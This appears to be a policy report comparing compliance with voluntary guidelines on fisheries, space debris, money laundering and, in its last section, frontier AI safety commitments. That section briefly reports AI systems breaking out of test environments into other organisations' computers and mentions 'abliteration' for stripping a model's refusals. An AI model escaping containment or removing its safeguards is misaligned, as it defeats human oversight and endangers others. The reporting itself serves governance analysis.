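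A score of 40 per cent is a combined grade for many partly fulfilled recommendations. It doesn't mean that a country follows 40 per cent of the clauses and ignores the rest, though press coverage could easily give that impression. Common Dreams, for example, reported that the failing countries complied with less than 40 per cent of the code.

A country's ranking also depends on how the researchers combined its grades on individual questions. Japan was one of only eight countries with more than 20 good grades, but it also had ten fails and did not make the top six overall. Namibia had only four fails and made the top six, although it did not have more than 20 good grades. Which of the two looks better depends on whether strong performance on some issues can make up for neglect of others.

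The researchers also had a point of view. The conservation group WWF helped pay for the study, one of its managers was a co-author, and the report recommended turning the main parts of Article 7 into binding law. This doesn't make the scores wrong, and critics can check them because the method is open. Pitcher and colleagues also found that their results correlated with independent measures of corruption, governance and environmental performance. The correlation is reassuring, but it may arise partly because well-run governments publish more of the documents that outside researchers need.

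### Watching satellites from the ground

Satellites are unusual because outsiders can see much of what their operators do. ESA (2026), the tenth edition of the European Space Agency's annual report on the space environment, uses orbit data from American and Russian catalogues together with the agency's own database. ESA's debris office prefers this to asking satellite owners, because some owners are hard to identify and others might not answer.

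To apply the 25-year rule, the analysts need to know when each mission ended. If a satellite has an engine, they look for changes in its orbit that natural forces don't explain, and treat the last such manoeuvre as the end of its working life. Some operators manoeuvre only rarely near the end, so ESA waits for a full calendar year without a manoeuvre before treating a mission as over, unless the satellite has made a controlled re-entry. This is why the 2026 edition covers satellites only up to 2024.

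A satellite without an engine drifts in the same way whether it is working or dead, so ESA estimates its working life from manoeuvring satellites of the same type (e.g. scientific or military). These estimates may be reasonable for a large group but quite wrong for an individual satellite.

ESA then works out how long the object will stay in orbit. Air resistance slows a light object with a large surface faster than a compact, heavy one. ESA measures this effect from how the orbit changes during long periods without manoeuvres, or calculates it from the object's design if the tracking data are inadequate. It then uses a computer model and a forecast of solar activity to project the orbit forward until re-entry.

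If the estimated lifetime is between five and 50 years, ESA repeats the calculation with start dates spread over the 11-year solar cycle. For near-circular orbits, it uses the median result. For very elongated orbits, which are harder to predict, it uses a more cautious figure that at least 90 per cent of the results do not exceed.

The table shows the share of satellites within each limit, for missions that ended since 2020. Apart from ESA's own figure of 57 per cent, the percentages are sums of categories in the report, rounded to whole numbers.

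| Mass of satellite | Within 25 years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 99% | 92% |
| 10 to 100 kg | 88% | 67% |
| 100 to 1,000 kg | 92% | 88% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 57% | 40% |

The heaviest satellites have the lowest compliance under both limits. A shorter limit makes the most difference for satellites between 10 and 100 kg, whose operators rarely make any detectable attempt to change how long the satellites stay in orbit. The good compliance of the 100 to 1,000 kg group comes mostly from constellations, large fleets of satellites that work together and often fly low enough for the atmosphere to remove them.

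ESA also reports compliance rates that exclude objects that comply without any action. Over the last decade, between 5 and 85 per cent of the remaining satellites met the 25-year limit, depending on the year, with a rising trend. Between 5 and 65 per cent met the five-year limit. For rocket bodies, the stages left over after a launch, the ranges were 45 to 90 per cent for the 25-year limit and 30 to 80 per cent for the five-year limit. Controlled re-entries of rocket bodies rose from 10 per cent to over 65 per cent in a decade.

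ESA warns that these compliance figures are all estimates and can change from one edition to the next. The definition of success has also changed. Until the fourth edition, the agency counted moving a satellite above low Earth orbit as a positive step, although the IADC guidelines did not endorse this. Differences between editions may therefore reflect a change in method rather than behaviour.

Tracking also misses some of what the guidelines recommend. From the ground, emptying a fuel tank can look like an ordinary manoeuvre, so ESA doesn't try to measure passivation. ESA can't always detect a small drag sail either, though it can still observe whether the satellite comes down. Its compliance figures for the five-year limit cover only the time in orbit, although its own standard also limits the risk of collision before re-entry.

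ESA's report deliberately doesn't name the owners of individual objects. This helps ESA present itself as a neutral observer. It also means that a government or customer can't use the report to find out which operators leave dead satellites in orbit, even though the underlying orbit data could often show this.

### How the choice of denominator changes the result

A compliance rate depends heavily on which satellites one counts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 satellites reach the end of their missions in one year. Of these, 800 are in low orbits and would re-enter within 25 years without any action. Operators bring 200 of the 800 down early anyway and leave the other 600 alone. The remaining 200 satellites are in higher orbits, where they would stay for more than 25 years. Operators successfully lower 40 of them and leave 160 in orbits that break the 25-year limit.

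In the following year the number of low satellites doubles, with the same share brought down early, and nothing changes in the higher orbits.

| Satellites counted | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| All satellites | 840 of 1,000 (84%) | 1,640 of 1,800 (91%) |
| Without those that comply through no action | 240 of 400 (60%) | 440 of 600 (73%) |
| Only those that had to act to comply | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

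All three rates are correct. The first helps estimate how much new debris will stay in orbit. The second shows how often disposal succeeds among operators who tried it or needed to. Only the third is limited to operators who had to make an extra effort to follow the guideline, and their behaviour did not improve in the second year.

ESA's real figures show the same effect. Among satellites of 100 to 1,000 kg whose missions ended since 2020, 92 per cent met the 25-year limit. Leaving out those that complied without any action lowers the rate only slightly, to about 87 per cent, because half of all the satellites in the group took disposal action even though they were in short-lived orbits. The 25-year rule was most meant to change the small minority that needed to act to meet the limit, and only about one in ten of those succeeded.

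The broader counts are also defensible. An operator may have chosen a low orbit because of the guideline, which would make its "natural" compliance partly a result of the guideline. Bringing a satellite down early also reduces the risk of collision, even if the satellite would have met the limit anyway. But the broader counts don't separate operators who chose a low orbit to avoid debris from those who chose it for faster internet connections.

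### What makes a guideline assessable

Compliance is easier to assess when a guideline sets a measurable threshold, such as the 25-year limit. But ESA's engineers have found with their own missions that a number isn't always enough. Reviewers from outside each project check whether it meets the agency's debris requirements, which became stricter in 2023. *Status of ESA Missions Compliance and Evolution of Requirements* (Letizia, de Courson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57 per cent of missions were closely aligned with the new approach.

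Some of the lowest compliance rates were for requirements that were hard to check by calculation. When two spacecraft fly close together, the chance of accidental contact must stay below 1 in 10,000, but ESA had not clearly defined the formula or the time period for calculating it. Compliance was below 50 per cent. Most projects also put off checking a requirement to protect astronomers' view of the sky until ESA's standard software could perform the check. Letizia and colleagues describe plans for a calculation method and a dedicated tool for close flying. A low rate may therefore sometimes mean that engineers do not know how to demonstrate compliance, rather than that they are ignoring the rule.

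Assessors also need to know the full population a guideline covers. Catalogues cover nearly all satellites and rocket stages in low Earth orbit, so ESA can calculate the share that complies. The fisheries researchers could choose countries by their reported catch, but illegal catches don't appear in official statistics. Money laundering is harder still to assess, because successful cases go undetected.

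The evidence should also come from a source that the assessed party doesn't control. Radar, for example, can show where a satellite is regardless of how its operator describes the disposal plan. Regulators and peer reviewers can partly achieve this independence by interviewing outsiders and checking documents against each other. Even in space, independent evidence is limited to what instruments can detect, so assessors still rely largely on operators' own reports about passivation.

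## Do voluntary guidelines change behaviour?

Some actors that comply with a voluntary guideline would have done the same without it, so a high compliance rate doesn't show that the guideline changed behaviour. Political scientists and lawyers argued about this problem in the 1990s, mostly in relation to treaties. Their arguments apply at least as well to voluntary texts, which usually have less enforcement.

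### Two explanations for high compliance

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On compliance*, assume that states generally intend to keep their promises. They call this an assumption because they think no empirical method can verify the overall level of compliance. They argue that states often fall short for reasons other than a decision to cheat, such as ambiguous wording, a lack of money or trained staff, or economic and social changes that put the target out of reach. They also think an agreement can work without strict compliance, as long as the overall level is acceptable to the parties.

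This became known as the managerial view because it treats failures as problems to manage rather than offences to punish. Its supporters recommend technical and financial help, better ways to settle disputes, and more transparency. They doubt sanctions do much good, since punishing another state is expensive and usually works only against weak states.

Chayes and Chayes cite a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who searched two hundred years of American foreign relations for inconvenient commitments that the government had seriously considered breaking. He found only forty cases of theoretical interest. The debate is hard to settle because such a finding could mean either that the United States usually keeps its word or that it seldom promises anything inconvenient.

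Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) think the second explanation is often right. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. The orchestras make about the same small number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. States can similarly choose agreements they already know they can keep.

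Downs and colleagues use the term "depth of cooperation" for how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, deeper agreements need more enforcement because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Suppose a state gains B in every period in which everyone keeps the agreement, and can gain an extra C by cheating once. If the others respond by suspending the agreement for n periods, cheating doesn't pay as long as

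C ≤ B × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

where δ is the weight the state gives to the next period compared with the present one. With their value of 0.95 for δ, a suspension of two periods costs the cheater about 1.85 times B, and a permanent suspension costs 19 times B. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut in tariffs, but even the threat of a permanent one can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they assumed.

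Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals under the Montreal Protocol came before states had ratified it. As trade agreements became more demanding, governments also strengthened enforcement. The GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), authorised retaliation only once in its history, while the WTO authorises it unless every member objects.

The two views predict different patterns of non-compliance. If Chayes and Chayes are right, non-compliance should be most common where the wording is vague or governments lack money or expertise, and clearer wording or technical help should reduce it. If Downs and colleagues are right, even rich and competent actors should fail to comply when a rule is burdensome, and compliance should fall as rules become stricter unless penalties rise too.

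Oil tankers are a useful test, although the rules for them were binding. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and Downs and colleagues report that discharges ran at 3 to 30 times the legal limit. Governments then agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, so that it would not mix with oil. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but almost every owner installed them. Port officials could check for a certificate and detain any ship without one, and detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day.

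Supporters of the managerial view credit transparency for this success, because an inspector can see a tank much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues reply that inspection would have achieved little without the threat of detention. Governments introduced both at about the same time, so the case can't show how much each contributed.

### How much of the debris trend is deliberate?

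The table uses ESA figures to compare all missions that ended since 1990 with those that ended since 2020, for the two heaviest classes of satellite. The percentages are rounded sums of ESA's categories. The first period includes the second, so the table understates the change.

| Outcome under the 25-year limit | 100–1,000 kg, since 1990 | 100–1,000 kg, since 2020 | Over 1,000 kg, since 1990 | Over 1,000 kg, since 2020 |
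|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit already met the limit | 66% | 91% | 54% | 41% |
| Operator moved the satellite to an orbit that met it | 4% | 1% | 1% | 6% |
| Operator carried out a controlled re-entry | Under 1% | Under 1% | 7% | 9% |
| Satellite did not meet the limit | 30% | 8% | 38% | 43% |

For satellites of 100 to 1,000 kg, nearly all of the improvement comes from the orbits they were already using, because far fewer satellites started outside the limit. Operators did not get better at moving the ones that did. Leaving out controlled re-entries, they successfully moved about 12 per cent of these satellites in the longer period, and only about 8 per cent since 2020.

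The heaviest satellites show the reverse. Their operators carried out more successful disposals, but compliance fell from 62 to 57 per cent because fewer of these satellites were in orbits that met the limit without any disposal. The compliance rate was therefore a misleading measure of operators' efforts for both classes.

Constellations account for most of the compliance with the 25-year limit in the 100 to 1,000 kg class. ESA estimates that their use of low orbits alone produces almost 90 per cent compliance. These orbits also suit the companies' business, which is consistent with the concession by Downs and colleagues that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have done more for international cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined.

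The guidelines may still have influenced the choice of orbit, partly through American licensing. Many constellation operators also bring satellites down early, but they would have reason to do this without any guideline, because a dead satellite in a crowded orbit threatens the rest of their fleet.

Deliberate effort is easier to identify in geostationary orbit, where there is no air resistance to remove dead satellites. Each year over the last decade, operators tried to move 85 to 100 per cent of satellites reaching the end of their lives out of the protected zone, and succeeded with 70 to 90 per cent. This doesn't prove that the guidelines caused the effort, since operators also want to keep valuable positions clear for replacement satellites.

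The rise in controlled re-entries of rocket stages is also deliberate, because operators have to steer the stages down. ESA links part of the rise to launches of large constellations, so the rise may largely reflect the practices of a few busy launch companies.

### Which view fits the debris record?

Most satellites that miss the 25-year limit show no sign of an attempt to meet it. Among satellites over 1,000 kg whose missions ended since 2020, 39 per cent missed the limit without any detectable attempt to meet it, and 4 per cent missed it despite an attempt. At first sight this supports Downs and colleagues, because operators of such large satellites seldom lack expertise.

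However, a satellite that breaks down before its operator can move it also looks like a case of no attempt, as does an old satellite designed without enough fuel for disposal. Chayes and Chayes could reasonably count both as a lack of capacity. Orbit data alone can't distinguish these cases from those in which an operator chose to use the remaining fuel for a longer mission.

Ambiguity is a poor explanation for missing the 25-year limit, since the IADC guidelines state the number clearly. It may matter more on other issues. ESPI finds that the international consensus on debris covers goals and principles more than practical measures, and that many texts lack concrete requirements on matters such as traffic coordination. Without a rule on who should move first, for example, operators have no requirement to follow.

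The debris record therefore supports part of each view. Operators comply most readily where it suits their business, as Downs and colleagues would expect, but some failures to comply probably result from old hardware and breakdowns that no penalty could now correct.

### Why ESA still calls compliance insufficient

The overall compliance rate gives small and large satellites equal weight, but a large one can produce many more fragments when it breaks up. The 43 per cent of heavy satellites that miss the limit are therefore a bigger problem than the same number of small ones would be.

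The 25-year limit also only slows the growth of debris, because a dead satellite can collide with something or explode while waiting to re-enter. ESA expects collisions among objects already in low Earth orbit to keep adding debris even if nobody launches anything again. The common target of 90 per cent successful disposal won't reduce debris by itself, and ESA wants the target raised to nearly 100 per cent.

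Accidental break-ups haven't become rarer either. They averaged 9.8 a year over the last two decades, compared with 9.3 over the whole space age. Propulsion systems caused 43 per cent of all break-ups in the last ten years, compared with 28 per cent over the whole space age, although the guidelines have recommended emptying fuel tanks since 2002. ESA attributes some of the most damaging events to designs with known faults.

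Passivation may have worked despite these figures. Launches have increased greatly, so the risk for each object may have fallen while the total number of break-ups stayed about the same. Some of the objects that broke up were launched before the guidelines existed. The most harmful break-ups, in which at least half the fragments stay in orbit for more than ten years, have also become less common. They averaged 1.5 a year over the last two decades, compared with 2.3 a year over the whole space age.

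ESA also projects that, if current launch and disposal patterns continue, the risk in low Earth orbit 200 years from now will be four times higher than a benchmark. The benchmark assumes 2014 launch traffic, before the large constellations, and broad compliance with the IADC guidelines. Better compliance by each operator can't offset the added risk if the number of satellites grows much faster than compliance improves.

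Chayes and Chayes mention a more extreme case of compliance without effectiveness. Members of the international whaling convention fully obeyed its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

### What grey-listing does to a country's finances

Researchers can study the FATF's grey list more rigorously than most guidelines, because each listing has a publication date. Listing doesn't formally restrict transactions with a country, so any financial effect must come from how banks and investors react.

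The best-known estimate comes from an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), which uses quarterly data on 89 economies from 2000 to 2017. Most are emerging or developing countries, but a few, such as Ireland and Singapore, are advanced economies. The paper excludes China because of its size and other unusual features.

A country on the list may also be losing foreign investment for other reasons, such as a recession or higher American interest rates. Kida and Paetzold therefore had a long list of other influences to account for. They used the lasso, a machine learning method that selects the most relevant variables and drops the rest. They estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Direct investment fell by 3.0 per cent of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9 per cent, and other flows such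 as bank loans by 3.6 per cent. (These parts add up to more than the total, probably because each comes from a separate estimate.)

The percentages are of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or about $25 billion a quarter, the estimate means that about $1.9 billion less would come in during a quarter. In a simpler comparison over time, inflows dropped sharply around the listing and then recovered. Unexplained entries in the countries' accounts also rose slightly, which suggests that some of the money had moved to informal channels.

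Earlier research found weaker effects. According to Kida and Paetzold, a study of 38 tax havens found little systematic change in their share of international banking. Another study, which used records of payment messages between banks, found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments but did not consistently send fewer.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank study, also finds that inflows fall after a country is listed, but by much less than the IMF found. It estimates a fall of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. One of its methods compares flows just before and just after the publication date, and gives a fall of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. A country's laws and institutions hardly change in that short time, so a sudden drop is more likely to come from the listing itself.

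The two papers measure slightly different things. Banks and investors often react while an evaluation is still under way, and Lagarda and Verastegui try to exclude this early reaction, so the full effect of a poor evaluation could be larger than their estimate. But the size of the gap between the two papers' estimates is a good reason not to treat 7.6 per cent as an established figure.

### Why banks react to a list that binds nobody

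International banks have to satisfy their own regulators that they aren't handling criminal money. When a country appears on the FATF's grey list, customers there become more expensive to check and riskier to keep. A bank may respond by asking for more documents, reducing credit or ending the relationship. It may do this even if it disagrees with the FATF's assessment, because it has to worry about how a regulator would view a decision to ignore the list.

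The political scientist Julia Morse calls this "market enforcement". Supporters of the managerial view often argue that governments seldom want to punish each other, because doing so hurts them diplomatically and economically. The grey list avoids this difficulty because the penalty comes from thousands of private decisions, and no government has to order a sanction. Downs and colleagues had suspected that decentralised enforcement of this general kind might work best.

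The list's effect still depends on binding law elsewhere. Banks take it seriously because national regulators can fine them or withdraw their licences. A similar list of badly behaved satellite operators would have less effect unless insurers, customers or licensing authorities had their own reasons to use it.

### Objections to the grey list

The main complaint about fairness is that listing hurts some countries much more than others. Lagarda and Verastegui find that the losses fall mostly on emerging and developing economies, and on those more open to trade and foreign capital. Richer countries can have serious gaps without facing the same pressure. The United States, for example, failed on company ownership but stayed out of the review pool. The people who lose access to payments or credit also usually aren't the officials who wrote the inadequate laws.

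The damage can also continue after a country reforms. Lagarda and Verastegui find that countries recover only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows after leaving the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they ended. This weakens the incentive to reform, since a government can't promise its businesses that completing the action plan will restore all they lost.

Another objection is that governments may learn to satisfy assessors without doing much about crime. Lagarda and Verastegui cite a 2025 study by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, which argues that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance and harm their economies. The FATF's own ratings make this plausible, since countries have improved their laws much more than their results.

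Defenders can reply that laws and institutions have to exist before they can work, and that the FATF now puts more weight on effectiveness. The financial studies can't settle the argument because they measure the penalty for a bad assessment, not how far governments changed their behaviour in response or whether criminals laundered less money. Lagarda and Verastegui state that their results don't show a reduction in money laundering.

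### When guidelines are more likely to work

Outside monitoring seems to help most when somebody can act on the results. Tanker owners changed their ships when port officials could see the equipment and detain a ship that lacked it. FATF assessments matter more because banks read FATF's list. Satellite tracking is at least as good as port inspections or FATF assessments, but heavy satellites still often miss the 25-year limit, and many of their operators face no obvious consequence.

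The consequence of failing to comply can be a lost licence, more expensive credit or a day in port instead of a legal penalty. To change behaviour, the loss has to be large compared with the cost of complying, which is why the $20,000 a day lost in port mattered more to tanker owners than the smaller fines that courts typically imposed.

A capable national authority also appears to matter, because international bodies rarely deal directly with the companies whose behaviour they want to change. Downs and colleagues credit the 200-mile zones, in which coastal states control fishing, with a dramatic improvement over the earlier international commissions. But having authority is not enough, since many countries with such zones still failed Pitcher and colleagues' later assessment of compliance with the fisheries code.

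The evidence for these conditions comes mainly from comparing a few cases, and the conditions often occur together. Countries with capable regulators also tend to be richer, publish better data and have companies that care about their reputation. Governments choose which guidelines to adopt, so a government that adopts a strict one may have wanted to solve the problem anyway. The link between formula marketing laws and breastfeeding has the same weakness.

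For most voluntary guidelines, no study compares similar actors with and without the guideline. The FCC's five-year rule could allow such a study, comparing satellites that need American approval with similar ones that don't. Researchers would have to separate the rule's effect from the commercial attraction of low orbits. They would also need to know who owns each satellite, which ESA's report deliberately leaves out.

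## What have AI developers and governments agreed to, and who has endorsed it?

Between October 2023 and December 2026, governments and AI companies produced at least six prominent texts on the safety of advanced AI. None creates a legal duty, and none contains a number as specific as the 25-year limit on satellites. The space agencies in the IADC worked out such limits before asking the United Nations to approve them. AI companies made public promises before anyone had written detailed technical guidelines for keeping them, and approval came from summits and groups of willing governments.

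### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7 governments began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency. On 30 October that year, two days before an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, they agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, ITPro reported in *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*. Government officials drafted the code, building on the OECD AI Principles.

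The code has eleven actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Developers should test for risks throughout a system's life, publish its capabilities and limitations, share information about incidents, and protect the model from theft. The code lists dangers that deserve particular attention, including models that copy themselves or help with biological weapons. It doesn't specify which tests to run or what result should stop a release, and each country can apply the actions in its own way.

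The G7 leaders welcomed the code and called on developers to commit to it, so governments approved this text before companies did. Support then spread outside the G7 through a Hiroshima Friends Group, which includes the United Arab Emirates and 49 other countries, according to the Emirati newspaper The National. In February 2025 the OECD added a reporting system, in which companies answer a questionnaire about how they apply the code.

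### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the two-day AI Seoul Summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025. Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, counts 20 signatories, including the chip company Nvidia.

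The commitments have four main parts:

- **Thresholds.** Each company sets the level at which a severe risk from a model would become intolerable, and assesses whether its models have reached it.
- **Mitigation.** The company explains how it will keep risks below that level.
- **Not developing or deploying.** If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company will not develop or deploy the model at all.
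- **Publication.** The company publishes a safety framework that sets all this out. The deadline was the next AI summit, in France in February 2025.

A company might decide, for example, that a model crosses a threshold if it gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. The company would then need safeguards that reliably prevent such help, and if it couldn't find any, it would have to abandon the model.

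Despite their promise of openness, companies may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to an extent that outweighs the benefit to society. They should still give more detail to trusted parties such as their home governments. Companies only have to explain how outside parties are involved in assessing risks, "if at all", so a company could comply by explaining that it consults nobody. Wilhelm reads the commitments more strongly, as saying that outsiders should take part.

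Tech Monitor reported at the time that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds for intolerable risk, although the companies had promised to consider the views of governments and other outsiders. Because each company sets its own thresholds, two companies can both keep their word while accepting very different risks.

Governments planned to deal with this later. On the summit's second day, 27 countries and the EU, but not China, agreed on a ministerial statement that set out an ambition to develop shared risk thresholds, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. They hoped to have proposals ready for the summit in France. That summit emphasised the benefits of AI, as Wilhelm describes, and ended without shared thresholds. In any case, the companies had to publish their frameworks by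 the same date, so they would have been writing their own thresholds while ministers were still discussing common ones.

Making promises in this order is defensible because tests for dangerous capabilities were still new in May 2024, and a number chosen then might soon have been wrong. The commitments gave companies a procedure to follow and critics a text to quote, without waiting for scientists to agree. But Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's warning about states that choose their own obligations applies even more to a company that writes its own thresholds.

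Governments' formal response to the company commitments was cautious. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the declaration by the leaders of the European Union and ten countries, including the United States. The host governments promoted the commitments enthusiastically, but in the declaration the leaders only "note" them, which stops short of formal approval.

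The text had some influence anyway. Wilhelm finds the same ideas in a set of Chinese AI safety commitments, although the Chinese government had not joined the ministerial statement in Seoul.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In September 2026 a group of political leaders issued demands of their own. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the statement on 21 September, after incidents in which AI systems had broken out of test environments and entered other organisations' computers. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three demands:

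1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. Evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
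3. UN members should build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain capability thresholds.

It carries 22 names: Stubb, Støre, the Finnish prime minister, the president of the European Commission, and leaders or foreign ministers from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

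Press reports give different totals, partly because they count different things. The 22 people on the official list represent 20 countries and the Commission, since Finland has two names on it. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* counts Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries, which matches the list. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), published a day after the launch, gives 21 countries and the Commission. The statement was open to new endorsements, so another country may have joined by then, or the report may have counted Finland twice.

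Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the Call. It adds that the Call creates no UN agency and sets no thresholds, so governments would have to negotiate both.

No AI company signed it either. This matters for the first demand because a company can promise to test its own models, but only a government can make testing mandatory for competitors. The countries where most frontier developers are based had not joined.

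### The White House Joint Commitment

Eight days later, the United States chose a domestic arrangement. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a meeting with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the commitment as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposed and Congress could not agree on.

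Under the commitment, companies will set up internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. They will have internal safety teams with enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. They will also arrange third-party evaluations. An independent board-level committee will review reports on how the controls are working.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Two months later, the White House set deadlines. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites a report by the news site Semafor that a White House task force expects the safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and the internal controls and review committees by 31 January 2027. Semafor calls these deadlines binding, but LaCasse says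 nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one.

Outsiders can check whether companies meet the deadlines, whereas the Seoul commitments gave them little to check after February 2025. But as Duball and LaCasse describe them, the four points concern how a company organises its oversight and don't include a level of risk at which it must stop. All six signatories had already accepted the idea of such a limit in the Seoul commitments, which Nvidia joined after the original signatories.

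### The Paris Declaration

France brought governments and companies together again on 9 November 2026. The Dutch government published the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) a day later. Nine countries signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. So did nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

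Early reports gave different numbers. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reported six countries and ten companies. It left out Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, which had probably not yet confirmed when it published. The missing tenth company is harder to explain because BetaKit doesn't name all ten. Some news outlets also called the text the "Paris Call", which makes it easy to confuse with the September statement.

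The declaration credits earlier efforts, including the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control, with laying "the groundwork" for cooperation. This wording is warmer than the "note" of 2024, and this time governments and companies signed the same text. But the declaration doesn't endorse the Seoul commitments individually, and it doesn't mention thresholds, which are their central idea.

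| Subject | What the signatories agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Who will write it, and by when |
| Publication | Publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Who decides which findings are sensitive |
| Safety standards | Ensure "strict compliance" with standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise | Which authority's standards apply to which company |
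| Outside testing | Developers will support it where it is appropriate and proportionate to the risk | When it is appropriate |
| Shutdown | Developers will have mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use | When they must use them |
| Incidents | Signatories recognise the value of stronger reporting and of exploring a cooperation mechanism | Whether anyone has to report |

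The common framework is the closest these texts come to a plan for technical guidelines. It would build on existing frameworks and be supported by common standards and tools. It would cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. An existing network of government institutes could help make test results comparable. The signatories did not assign any body to write the framework or set a date for it, whereas the eight states that proposed the work plan on space debris in 2001 named the drafters and sketched a timetable.

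The promise to comply with recognised standards could be the most important one. It matters more when a national authority recognises a standard without requiring it than when the authority makes it compulsory, because companies under its jurisdiction would then have to comply anyway. If a British agency recognised a voluntary standard for testing whether models help with cyberattacks, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI could hardly call it optional, at least in Britain, and no government would have to pass a law or negotiate another declaration. The promise has no effect where no authority has recognised a standard.

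It is also unclear how far this reaches, because the declaration doesn't limit "competent national authorities" to those of the nine signatory countries. A critic could argue that American companies should therefore follow standards recognised in Washington too. A company could reply that it meant only the authorities that already supervise it.

Qualifications weaken other promises. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already works with outside evaluators may not need to change anything. The September Call had demanded mandatory testing and sufficient access. Finland, Norway, Canada, Bahrain and the Netherlands signed both texts, which suggests they accepted softer wording in November to get companies to sign.

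The shutdown promise explicitly covers models that a company is still training or using only internally, which is new and useful. However, it sets no conditions under which a company must shut a model down, so a company could build the mechanism and never use it. The Seoul commitments at least described a situation in which a company must not go ahead. The promise also applies only to models "within their control", so it excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, once other people have copies. Developers acknowledged the problem of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but promised no particular measure against it.

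For their part, governments committed to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised that laws should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak. The wording largely supports this criticism, although fewer companies might have signed a stricter text.

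### The Dumfries House Principles and other recent texts

The newest text is a set of ten principles that the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that promotes relations with the United States, published at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026. King Charles III had invited leading figures in AI to Dumfries House in Scotland that September, and the foundation ran confidential talks afterwards.

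Participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon helped to write the Dumfries House Principles on AI, according to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026). LaCasse, citing the BBC, describes companies as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) announces the principles' publication, and it is not certain that each company formally signed anything.

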